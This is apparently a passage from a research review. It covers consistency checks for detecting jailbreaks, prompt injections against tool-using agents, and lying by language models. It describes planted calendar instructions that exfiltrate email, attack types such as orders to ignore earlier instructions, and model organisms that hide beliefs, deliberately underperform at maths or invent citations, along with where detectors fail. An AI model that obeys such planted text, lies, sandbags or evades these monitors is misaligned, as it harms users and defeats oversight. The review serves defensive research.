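A larger resampling experiment supports the point about uniform refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, at four levels of randomness, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label varied for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model.

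The decision never changed for the other 72% to 82% of requests. In five runs at the highest level of randomness, the labels differed for 13% to 24% of requests, so a check that compared these decisions would have raised no alarm on at least three quarters of all requests. Larsen did not test prompts with a jailbreak added, which might be less stable.

The disagreements also depend on how the labels are defined. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests had at least one change of label, but only 11.4% did if partial help counted as refusal. Some changes came from the judge alone. With random sampling turned off, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers in 154 cases, and the judge still gave mixed labels in nine of them. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that measured jailbreak success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when ten verdicts had to agree, but not when the judge's own randomness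 was turned off.

Inconsistent refusals of harmless prompts are a bigger problem for an operator, because they cause false alarms. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five variants of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. They tested nine models on the roughly 10,000 prompts that passed their quality checks, and found that a model sometimes accepted one wording and refused a near-identical one. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of the prompts and Llama 2 7B 59.1%. The other seven models, including GPT-4o mini and o3, refused between 1.9% and 8.2%.

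They also compared each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted prompts, and scored how much the prompts differed in their embeddings, word probabilities and perplexity. The "confusion rate" is the share of refusals that scored at least 0.75, and it ranged from 0.4% for Qwen 3 8B to 50.1% for Llama 2 13B. The accepted prompts need not be variants of the same request, so the rate doesn't measure how often rewording a prompt changes the decision, and it doesn't translate directly into a false positive rate for a paraphrase check.

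Qwen 3 8B refused 4.7% of the prompts, which limits how often comparing its answers could cause a false alarm. Suppose an operator compares five wordings of each request and raises an alarm if the model refuses some but not all of them. If the model always refuses either all five wordings or none, there are no false alarms. If each refusal falls on a different request, 23% of requests cause one. The true rate lies between these extremes, and it applies to prompts chosen to look risky, not to ordinary traffic.

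Some of the contradictory decisions may be reasonable, because the variants differed enough from the original that the rewording can make a request sound more dangerous. The researchers accepted variants with a similarity to the original of at least 0.60, where 1 is identical, and some variants deliberately softened or hardened the keywords.

Detectors that do not compare answers also have trouble with borderline prompts. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* tested five commercial and open classifiers that score how harmful a text looks. At their default thresholds, they flagged between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases. Setting the threshold for each prompt from its own paraphrases brought false alarms to between 11% and 23%, but detection of harmful prompts fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five then caught only 10% to 14% of harmful prompts, about the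 rate at which they flagged harmless text. A consistency check that flags some borderline requests is therefore not necessarily worse than these classifiers, but none of these studies compared the two on the same prompts.

### Why the favourable tests came out differently

The audit's results differ from the earlier ones partly because the attacks were different. SmoothLLM did best against machine-tuned suffixes, which Pratap and colleagues did not use. Newer smoothing research still relies largely on automated attacks. For example, the 2026 paper *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* reports good results against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo.

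Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because PAIR and AutoDAN also produce readable text and semantic smoothing worked well against both. Researchers also chose the attacks differently. Automated tools keep revising a prompt until it works on a particular model, so the undefended success rate starts near 100% and can hardly rise. The prompts in the audit were already in public circulation, and most of them failed against most of the models, so success rates had plenty of room to rise.

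Choosing attacks that have already worked also makes them look more fragile than they are. If a prompt succeeds 60% of the time, a researcher who keeps it after one success will see it fail on 40% of later runs, even if nobody changes a character. These failures still help a detector, because an unreliable attack is easier to catch, but they give little evidence about whether altering the prompt contributed to them. Comparing altered copies with an equal number of exact repeats would separate the effect of the alterations from chance.

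The favourable results for smoothing also came mainly from older models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5), while the audit used much newer ones. Newer models may be better at reading damaged text, which would help a fluent attack survive scrambling. They also refuse more of the public jailbreaks. Choosing one of the four resistant models protected far better against the audit's single-turn prompts than adding any defence to Phi-4 or Granite.

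Finally, JailGuard's tests included only attacks that had worked, whereas *The Consistency Confound* counted every harmful prompt and had no rule for flagging unanimous refusals. The second study's high miss rate doesn't contradict JailGuard's result, because a detector can be good at catching unstable harmful answers and still miss every attack that the model refuses in the same words each time.

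These results give some reason to use smoothing against copied suffix attacks, but little reason to expect it to stop fluent jailbreaks on current models. They don't show how well a more sensitive check that reacts to a single odd answer would work. Testing one would require fluent prompts that reliably jailbreak a current model, and harmless but borderline prompts to measure false alarms.

### Evidence from deployed systems

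All of these results come from prompts that researchers collected or wrote, not from live product traffic. There is much less evidence about deployment. RSA Conference, which organises events for the security industry, says that industry guidelines have started to suggest consistency measures but that "standard implementation details are scarce". It presents jailbreak detection as a possible use and suggests that measuring inconsistent refusals might make existing filters more robust.

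That is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how well such a check performs. To judge a deployed check, an outsider would need to know how many queries it examined, how many alarms it raised, how many of those alarms were for real attacks, and how many attacks were found in some other way. The last figure is the hardest to obtain, because the check's own records don't include the attacks it missed.

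## Experiments that re-run an agent without the user's request

In a prompt injection, the user's request and the planted instruction come from different sources, so an operator can remove either one, re-run the agent and check whether its next action changes. A jailbreak is in the same prompt as the harmful request, so an operator can reword the prompt but can't easily remove the attack and keep the rest.

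MELON masks the user's request. A hijacked agent is following the text it has read, so its next action stays much the same. Zhu and colleagues express this as

P(next action | request, earlier actions, text read) ≈ P(next action | text read)

For an agent that nobody has hijacked, the left side should be much larger than the right.

### How MELON decides

MELON applies this test every time the agent is about to act. In the original run, the agent sees the full context and proposes its next tool calls, which MELON delays. In the masked run, MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral task, asking the same model to summarise a file and follow any instructions in it. The "file" contains everything the agent's tools have returned so far. Deleting the request without replacing it works less well, because a model that sees only a series of tool results may continue the pattern and invent further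 calls.

MELON stores every tool call from the masked runs because the agent can follow a planted instruction at different steps in the two runs. In the masked run, the agent has no user request to work on, so it often follows the instruction immediately, whereas in the original run it may finish part of the user's task first. The stored calls let MELON match the agent's current call with one made several steps earlier in the masked run.

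To compare two calls, MELON writes each as a short piece of text, keeping only the details that matter for security. For an email it keeps the recipients, and for a payment the recipient and the amount. A separate model turns each text into a vector φ, and the similarity of calls c and h is

sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| × |φ(h)|)

If any proposed call has a similarity above 0.8 to any stored call, MELON flags an attack and stops the agent before the call runs.

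Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise tomorrow's calendar. The agent opens the calendar and finds a dentist's appointment and a budget meeting. In the attacked version, the budget meeting's description also contains an instruction to email the calendar to an outsider.

| Calendar | Original run | Masked run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Writes a summary | Writes a summary | No tool calls to compare, so no alarm |
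| Injected, and the agent obeys | Proposes an email to the outsider | Proposes an email to the outsider | The calls match, so MELON stops the agent |
| Injected, but the agent ignores it | Writes a summary | Proposes an email to the outsider | The agent proposed no call, so no alarm |

MELON is meant to flag only successful attacks. In the last case, a simpler rule that flagged any tool call in the masked run would have interrupted an agent that was doing the user's task.

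Zhu and colleagues call the defence "provable", but the proof covers a version that averages the similarity over n different neutral tasks, while the main experiments used only one. If the expected similarity is μ and the threshold is θ, the chance of an error is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With 100 neutral tasks, a threshold of 0.5 and expected similarities of 0.3 for harmless runs and 0.7 for attacked ones, the bound is about 0.03%. It assumes that errors are independent across runs, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time.

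### Tests on AgentDojo

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON with GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack agents with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. The four attacks planted a bare to-do item, an order to ignore earlier instructions, a fake system message, or a fake message from the user that included the user's and the model's names.

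Two of the five rival defences change the prompt. One marks where outside text begins and ends, and the other repeats the user's request after each tool result. A third, the tool filter, has the model choose the tools it needs in advance and blocks the others. The last two check the outside text for injections, one with a trained classifier and the other by asking GPT-4o. MELON-Aug combines MELON with the repeated request. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

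| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average | Attacks that succeeded, fake user message | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.06% | 51.03% | 69.08% | 80.41% |
| Marked boundaries | 13.39% | 43.56% | 69.75% | 82.47% |
| Repeated request | 9.18% | 28.93% | 77.86% | 83.51% |
| Tool filter | 2.34% | 6.52% | 65.54% | 65.98% |
| Trained classifier | 2.58% | 8.43% | 21.34% | 38.14% |
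| GPT-4o as detector | 1.27% | 2.54% | 20.83% | 81.44% |
| MELON | 0.24% | 0.95% | 58.78% | 68.04% |
| MELON-Aug | 0.32% | 1.27% | 68.72% | 76.29% |

The headline figures, 0.32% attack success and 68.72% of tasks completed, are for MELON-Aug. MELON alone let through two fewer attacks out of 2,516. The averages also make every defence look better than it is, because three of the four attacks succeeded only 3.5% to 5.6% of the time with no defence. The fourth attack, a fake user message, is a better test, and MELON cut its success rate from 51% to about 1%.

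However, with MELON the agent completed only 33% of the users' tasks under that attack, compared with 54% when undefended. MELON ends the whole run when it detects an attack, so the user's task fails too. With MELON-Aug the agent completed 52%, presumably because the repeated request makes it less likely to obey the planted text, so MELON stops it less often.

On the other two models, MELON-Aug reduced average attack success from 15.78% to 0.56% (o3-mini) and from 28.50% to 0.72% (Llama). Llama completed almost as many tasks under attack as before, but o3-mini's completion rate fell from 46.5% to 37.3%. The tool filter stopped every attack on these two models by blocking nearly all tools, which left the agents completing about 6% of their tasks.

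Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of MELON one at a time, using GPT-4o and the fake user message. Deleting the request instead of replacing it raised attack success from 0.95% to 2.70%, and removing the store raised it to 1.75%. Comparing full responses instead of only the tool calls raised it to 17.33%, because two runs can make the same malicious call but surround it with different text. The threshold and the choice of neutral task mattered little. Attack success stayed between 0.95% and 1.43% with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and with tasks such as translation or grammar checking.

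Of 66 attacks that evaded detection across the three models, 73% worked entirely through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON can't catch these because it compares only tool calls. In another 15%, the agent already had information that the attack asked for, so the original run skipped a call that the masked run made.

### Later tests of MELON

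Other researchers have since compared MELON with their own defences. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of three attacks succeeded at most about 1% of the time, but Claude completed only about 42% of tasks under attack, half its rate without the defence. *AgentSentry* used a larger version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases, where MELON let through an average of 1% to 2% of attacks on three models. It also flagged 14% to 24% of harmless tasks, compared with 9% in the original test.

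He and colleagues got a security result similar to the original test's on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not on Llama 3.3 70B, where MELON only reduced attack success from 15.5% to 10.5%, compared with 1.3% in the original test. The gap is surprising because He and colleagues had removed the attacks that work through text alone. The two studies used partly different attacks, but their results differ even for an attack they share, the order to ignore earlier instructions, which succeeded 1.3% of the time in the first study and 7.3% in the second. Llama often writes malformed tool calls, so small differences in the software around it may affect the results.

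These results suggest that MELON usually stops fixed attacks but has considerable drawbacks for users. We can learn little from them about attackers who adapt to MELON, against whom it does much worse. Developers of competing defences also have less reason to tune MELON carefully than to tune their own systems.

### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

In the original test, all nine of MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o were on tasks where the user had asked the agent to act on instructions in outside material. One user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill listed the account to pay. In the masked run, the agent read the same line and proposed the same payment, so the calls matched.

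Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real security risks, since the agent would be following unverified instructions. This is a reasonable argument for asking the user to confirm a payment. But MELON would raise the same alarm for a genuine bill and a forged one, so the alarm can't help the user tell them apart. If an operator's customers mainly want their bills paid, most of the agent's work would trigger an alarm.

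AttriGuard, which keeps the request and weakens the outside text, tends to make the opposite mistake, because an item an attacker adds to a to-do list can look like part of the request. The AttriGuard tests left out such tasks, along with attacks that need no tool call. This removed 62 of 944 attack cases, a small part of the benchmark, but such tasks may be more common in real use.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates requests by how much the user leaves open. Some specify both the action and its details, some specify the action but leave the details to a document, and some leave the action itself to the document. Attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind. Ma and colleagues note that people typically delegate details to an agent, so a benchmark made mostly of precise requests would make agents look safer than they are.

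Kim and colleagues give an example in which the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely. The notice announces a rent increase of 100, and an attacker has added a demand for a payment to unlock the full document. With their defence, the agent ignored the demand and updated the rent. This required a second language model, in addition to comparing runs, to remove the planted instruction and keep the facts. The second model kept the rent increase because the notice stated it as a fact. If the landlord had written an instruction such as "change your standing order", the model might have removed that too.

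*APEX* (2026) objects that these tests measure what drove an action, "not what the user authorized". The two match in most tasks, but a user can authorise an action that a document drives. To handle those cases, the operator needs a separate statement of what the agent may do, such as a list of approved payees.

### Known answers and separate passages

A known-answer test checks outside text before the agent acts on it. In *DataSentinel* (2025), the defender generates a random seven-character key and tells a detection model to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. The key should appear in the output if the text is an ordinary calendar, but it may be missing if the text contains an instruction that takes control of the model, so the defender treats a missing key as a sign of an attack. One run is enough because the defender knows the correct answer in advance.

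DataSentinel can miss an instruction that influences an agent but doesn't distract the detection model from the easy task of repeating a key. When He and colleagues tested DataSentinel on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the success rate of the fake user message only from 33% to 26%. A likely reason is that this attack asks the agent to do an extra task and then return to its original one, so a model could obey and still repeat the key.

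Another design limits how much any one piece of text can influence the answer. *RobustRAG*, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), is for systems that look up passages before answering a question. It divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. Suppose an attacker wrote one of ten retrieved passages. If the model answers from each passage separately, the attacker can change at most one of the ten answers, however persuasive the planted text is. With two groups of five, the same passage could change one of the two answers.

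This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but it needs several independent sources that can each answer the question. Voting can't protect an agent that has to act on a single email, and an attacker who writes most of the passages controls the result. The method is meant to replace the answer. Disagreement between groups would be a poor sign of an attack, since a passage that lacks the relevant fact may also produce a different answer.

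### Tracing an action to its cause

The 2026 methods try to find which part of the context produced an action, so that they can remove that part and let the agent continue. CausalArmor does this only when the agent proposes something consequential, such as sending a message or changing a file. It removes the user's request and each tool result in turn and measures how much less likely the action becomes. For a part X of the context, the influence on action Y is

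influence of X = log P(Y | everything) − log P(Y | everything except X)

Suppose an agent is about to send an email, and the probability of that action is 0.80. Removing the user's request lowers the probability to 0.70, while removing a web page the agent has read lowers it to 0.01. The request's influence is then 0.13 and the page's is 4.38, so the page is driving the action. By default, CausalArmor intervenes whenever a piece of outside text has more influence than the request. It divides both values by the length of the action, which doesn't change which is larger. Many providers of commercial models don't release these probabilities, so CausalArmor estimates them with a small open model, Gemma 3 12B.

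CausalArmor then cleans the responsible text and erases the agent's later reasoning, which may already follow the planted instruction. Without erasing the reasoning, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. Because most harmless actions need no cleaning, the agent took 22% to 30% longer on tasks with no attack, whereas MELON more than doubled the time.

To weaken the outside text, AttriGuard rewrites structured data as plain sentences and turns "You should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent. It gives the second run the agent's actual history of actions to keep the two runs from differing for reasons unrelated to an attack. The proposed call is allowed if the second run makes the same call, or if a judging model decides that a call with different details still fits the user's task. Against GPT-4.1 mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded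 when AttriGuard only rewrote structured data as sentences, and none succeeded when it used both kinds of rewriting.

*AgentSentry*'s four runs can show both that a planted instruction is present and that the agent has started to obey it. In one test, a user wanted a lunch added to a calendar, and an existing event contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to an attacker. In the first two steps, the masked run proposed the attacker's action, but the agent's own actions were looking up a contact and creating the lunch event. The agent still proposed both when the system cleaned the calendar text, so the system raised no alarm. At the third step, the agent proposed reading the unread email, but it no longer did so when the text was cleaned. The system blocked the action, and the agent finished the task from the cleaned text.

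The table compares each method's results in its developers' own tests with its results in *AgentSentry*, which ran all four methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. Each range covers the different models' averages over attacks.

| Method | What it changes | Attacks that succeeded, developers' test | Attacks that succeeded, joint test | Harmless tasks flagged, joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
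| MELON | Replaces the request | 0.2–1.3% | 1.0–1.9% | 14–24% |
| CausalArmor | Removes the request and each tool result in turn | 0.1–0.5% | 12.0–13.0% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | Weakens commands in outside text | 0% | 1.5–7.3% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | Replaces the request, cleans the text, or both | 0% | 0% | 2–5% |

AgentSentry has the best results, but its developers also ran the joint test. CausalArmor and AttriGuard both did much worse in that test than in the papers that introduced them, and AgentSentry might do worse in someone else's. None of the 949 attacks on AgentSentry succeeded, which puts the true success rate for those attacks below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. The evidence on false alarms is weaker because the test used only 97 harmless tasks per model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%.

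Much of AgentSentry's advantage over MELON comes from letting the agent continue after an alarm. On 560 attacked office tasks, AgentSentry completed 92% of the users' requests. A version that detected attacks in the same way but stopped the agent at the alarm completed 55%, and neither version let an attack succeed. Continuing also makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user may still get the result. But the extra runs made harmless tasks take 2.2 times as long and use 2.5 times as many tokens.

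Longer tasks are harder to defend. In 96 attacked tasks where the agent read between three and 24 items, 11 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. Some of these attacks left the requested email and its recipient unchanged but added information that the user hadn't asked to share. When AgentSentry checked single steps without using the trend across several, 43 of 48 such attacks succeeded, compared with seven against the full system. False facts are also difficult, because an attacker who changes an account number without adding an instruction leaves no command to remove.

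Tracing can also help after an attack has succeeded. *AgentTracer* (2026) works backwards through an agent's logs to find where a planted instruction entered. It identified the entry point in more than 85% of 45 cases where text stored in one session affected the agent in a later one. It relies partly on the agent's recorded reasoning and works less well when an operator has kept only the tool calls.

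## Experiments that question a lying model again

The agent defences look for outside text that has taken control of a model. Someone who suspects a model of lying often has no such text to remove, because the model may have learned to lie in training, or a stranger may control it and have hidden the instruction to lie. Their remaining option is to ask the model more questions and compare its replies.

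Most of these researchers, unlike Ren and colleagues, count any assertion the model believes to be false as a lie, whatever its aim. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) leave out the aim because it isn't clear what an intention would be in a language model. They count an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt.

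Under this definition, a liar's answers need not vary. A model that is guessing may put the Eiffel Tower in London in one run and in Rome in the next. But if a model can correctly place the tower in Paris and has a reason to answer London, that reason is the same in every run, so its answers will agree. Resampling might catch a model instructed only to give a false answer, since it could give a different one each time. Within one conversation, however, the earlier lie is in the model's context when it answers the next question, so the lie is easy to repeat.

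### Direct questions and unrelated ones

Pacchiardi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked follow-up questions such as "Are you sure about that?" It reaffirmed its lies more than 80% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when it first reasoned privately about what to say. Some of the prompts told it to stay consistent. Training can also make a model more persistent. A version of GPT-3 trained to lie on single questions and answers reaffirmed its lies 47% of the time, while a version trained on dialogues that included a follow-up question always did.

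Longer questioning helped only a little. GPT-3.5 often gave the true answer after a conversation about the morality of lying, or after the user said it could stop lying, but it never admitted lying. A user who doesn't know the truth then has two conflicting answers, and the model can often give a reasonable explanation for the change. A model can also avoid the question. In *RogueAI* (2026), a game in which people questioned a truthful and a deceptive agent, the deceptive one replied with questions three times as often.

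Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore ask 48 fixed yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the particular lie. Some are about lying in general, some are about simple facts, and some are nonsense. They ask each question straight after the suspected lie, then reset the conversation before asking the next, so that one reply can't influence another. A simple classifier combines the replies:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)))

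Here xᵢ is 1 if the reply to question i is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The classifier learns the weights wᵢ and the constant b from examples of lies and honest answers. The table shows the size of some weights, which come from a separate classifier for each of the three groups of questions.

| Question | Size of weight | Reply that suggests honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Does it feel bad to say things that aren't true? | 2.41 | Yes |
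| A nonsense question about blob fish dancing ballet | 1.86 | No |
| Is Venezuela located in Asia? | 1.71 | No |
| Is the previous statement accurate? | 1.20 | Yes |
| Are you sure? | 0.11 | Yes |

A suspicious reply to the first question multiplies the odds of a lie by about 11, while one to "Are you sure?" multiplies them by only 1.1. One direct question, which asks whether the statement was accurate, does provide some evidence of lying.

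Unrelated questions can work where direct ones fail because a direct question makes it obvious which reply would protect the lie. A question about Venezuela has no such reply, so the answer depends more on how the model is behaving in general. The classifier's score had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie in reply to the next question. The score stayed low when the researchers inserted false answers as if a truthful model had given them. The classifier therefore seems to measure how likely the model is to keep lying, and it can miss a model that lies once and then tells the truth.

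Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5 and then applied it unchanged to other models and other kinds of lie.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new kinds of question | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, lying about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3 trained to lie, four versions | 0.94–1.00 |
| Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| LLaMA 30B trained to lie, four versions | 0.75–1.00 |
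| LLaMA 7B trained to lie, five versions | 0.46–1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 in a role with a motive to lie, such as a salesperson | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The detector transfers surprisingly well to other models, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. The weakest results for GPT-3.5 are for lies it hadn't been asked to tell, though using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies raised the last score to 0.74. The result for single-topic lies is also less clean because GPT-3.5's lying spread beyond the topic. It got 27% of the questions on other topics wrong, compared with 9% when told to be honest.

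### Contradictions between hard and easy questions

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) look for deception under ordinary prompts that give the model no reason to lie. They treat strategic inconsistency between the model's answers to related questions as the sign of deception.

Their task is a puzzle about who can contact whom. Suppose Ann can contact Ben, Ben can contact Cara, and Dan can contact Eve. Contacts pass along the chain, so Ann can also contact Cara, but the only links are those the puzzle states or implies. The researchers first ask the model whether Ann can contact Eve. The correct answer is no, because nothing connects Cara to Dan. They then ask about a shorter stretch of the chain with the same gap, such as whether Cara can contact Dan. A model that answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second has contradicted itself, because Ann could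 reach Eve only through the link that the second answer denies.

They compute two scores. The behaviour score is the probability of this kind of contradiction:

δ = P(wrong on the long question and right on the short one)

The intention score compares complete chains, where the right answer is "yes", with broken chains of the same length:

ρ = log[P(right on a complete chain) / P(right on a broken chain)]

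A positive ρ means the model tends to invent links, and a negative ρ means it tends to overlook them. Both scores combine the results of asking whether one person can contact another and whether they *cannot*, which cancels out any general preference for the word "yes".

Wu, Du and colleagues tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people. In most models, both scores rose as the chains got longer. The rise began at about five people for Phi-4 and about 20 for stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ten people, the behaviour score was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.28 for GPT-4o and zero for o4-mini. Larger models tended to do better, but the trend was weak. Models that scored high on one measure usually scored high on the other, which the researchers interpret as evidence of systematic deception.

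They acknowledge that neither score is enough by itself, because a high δ could come from a model that guesses when a question is too hard, and a high ρ from a systematic mistake. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of lying, but a confused model can produce them too. Suppose a model solves every short chain but loses track of long ones, and when it loses track it says the chain is complete 80% of the time. It will be right on 80% of the complete chains it loses track of and 20% of the broken ones, so ρ is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. It will also contradict itself on 80% of those broken chains, so δ is 0.8. As the chains get longer, it will lose track more often, and both scores will rise without the model ever saying anything it believes to be false.

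Several of the paper's results fit this explanation. When the researchers repeated the long question instead of asking a shorter one, GPT-4o's contradiction rate fell from 45% to 0.5%, so the models seem to correct themselves mainly because the second question is easier. The paper describes this control in two ways, and in one of them the repeated question also supplies the missing link. The written reasoning of two Qwen models contained no stated intention to deceive. On broken chains of 40 people, Qwen3-235B averaged about 29,000 characters of reasoning on the long question but only 6,500 when it went on to contradict itself, so it seems to have taken a shortcut in those cases.

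One prompt gave the models a motive to deceive by having the user say they had a strong intuition that a path existed. This moved the intention scores of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B towards inventing links but hardly changed their behaviour scores. If contradictions between hard and easy questions were a sign of deception, the motive should have made them more common.

Qwen3-30B gave a better candidate for dishonesty when it wrote that it had checked all possible paths, although its reasoning had left out some of the names. Even that could be a careless summary. To separate deception from confusion, an experiment would have to change only the motive and keep the question equally hard, as Ren and colleagues do when they ask for the same fact with and without pressure. The contradictions are still useful to an operator because they show that the answer to the long question can't be trusted.

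### Prompted lies and trained lies

The largest of these studies, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers first told 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. They wrote 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

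They then trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad behaviour so that researchers can test detectors on them. Each is a version of one of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some treat the user as a woman or as a man and deny knowing the user's gender. Others make deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, or invent citations. Each discusses its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer.

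Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. The first is a version of the unrelated-questions classifier that uses 50 questions and is retrained for each model. The second asks the model whether it lied in its last message and uses a probe to read its internal activations as it answers. The third uses a probe to read the activations during the original answer. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which sees the model's reasoning and answer but not any instruction to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

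| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, model organisms | AUROC, model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| "Did you lie?" with a probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

On prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the organisms, asking unrelated questions detected lies no better than guessing. The probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but missed most lies at the chosen threshold, which was meant to flag only 1% of ordinary replies. A lower threshold would catch more, but choosing one well requires known lies from a similar model.

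The unrelated questions failed even without the training. When Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.51. A likely reason is that the lie is narrow. If the classifier detects a general inclination to lie, as the 2023 results suggest, it will find little in a model that lies about only one fact. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on this prompted version, so its lower score on the model organisms probably comes from the training.

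The judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the selection of training examples helped it. Cooney and colleagues discarded examples whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so the organisms tend to write down the evidence that the judge looks for. A model that lied without writing about it would be harder to catch. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't produce separate reasoning, the judge scored only 0.53.

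Lies that a model tells because its situation rewards them may fall between these two kinds. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B. Probes trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on spontaneous lies. Probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.98 on instructed ones. The loss in accuracy is much smaller than on the organisms, but the result comes from a single model, and another language model decided which spontaneous answers were deceptive.

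### What a translation can expose

One of Cooney and colleagues' examples shows how an indirect question can reveal a belief that a model hides when asked directly. They asked a model organism that treats the user as a woman to translate into French a few sentences in which the speaker describes a pleasant trip to a bakery. The English sentences don't indicate the speaker's gender, but the French translation has to, and the model chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When they asked directly whether it believed the user was male or female, the model said it had no information.

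Together, the two answers suggest that the model is using a belief it denies having, though neither is suspicious by itself. The comparison doesn't require a confession or access to the model's reasoning or activations. A request for a translation also doesn't reveal what the operator wants to know, which avoids the main weakness of direct follow-ups.

A single translation is weak evidence, however, because a model that knows nothing about the user still has to choose a form. Suppose the organism uses the feminine in 70% of translations and an ordinary model does so in 20%. One feminine translation multiplies the odds that the model has the hidden belief by 3.5, and three independent ones multiply them by about 43. If one model in a thousand had such a belief, three feminine translations would raise the probability only to about 4%. An operator would need more translations and would have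 to measure how often ordinary models choose the feminine.

Cooney and colleagues used questions like this to check what their organisms believed. They did not test the questions as a fifth detector, so the method has no measured false positive rate. On questions unlike those in training, the two pairs of gender organisms assumed the intended gender in 60% and 78% of cases, counting those where the assumption appeared only in the reasoning. Many single questions would therefore not reveal the assumption.

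The same approach could expose the model organism that underperforms at maths. It makes mistakes on purpose only in English, so an operator could ask it to solve the same problems in English and in Spanish. Consistently better answers in Spanish would be odd enough to investigate. But the operator has to think of comparing languages, and nothing in the English answers suggests doing so.

### Role-play and misleading cues

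Lie detectors can also respond to something that often accompanies lying, rather than to lying itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) took probes from earlier research and tested them on three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

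The "Did you lie?" probe initially had an AUROC of 0.901 on Llama 3.3 70B. In that test, however, every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed an ordinary prompt, so a detector could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both the true and false answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.328, which means the probe usually gave the true answer a higher lie score than the false one.

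Whether this is a failure depends on the definition of lying. A character who believes the earth is flat is being insincere when it says "the earth is round", and the probe may be tracking the character's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues prefer to use the assistant's beliefs as the standard because users see the same falsehood regardless of why the model produced it. The result therefore matters more to an operator who wants to catch false statements than to one who only wants to catch insincerity.

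The result of another test is harder to explain away. The model was told to solve a sum and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the formatting instruction. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.141, worse than chance, apparently because it classified disobeying the instruction as lying. All but one of the other earlier probes also did worse than chance, and the exception gave reversed results on some other tests.

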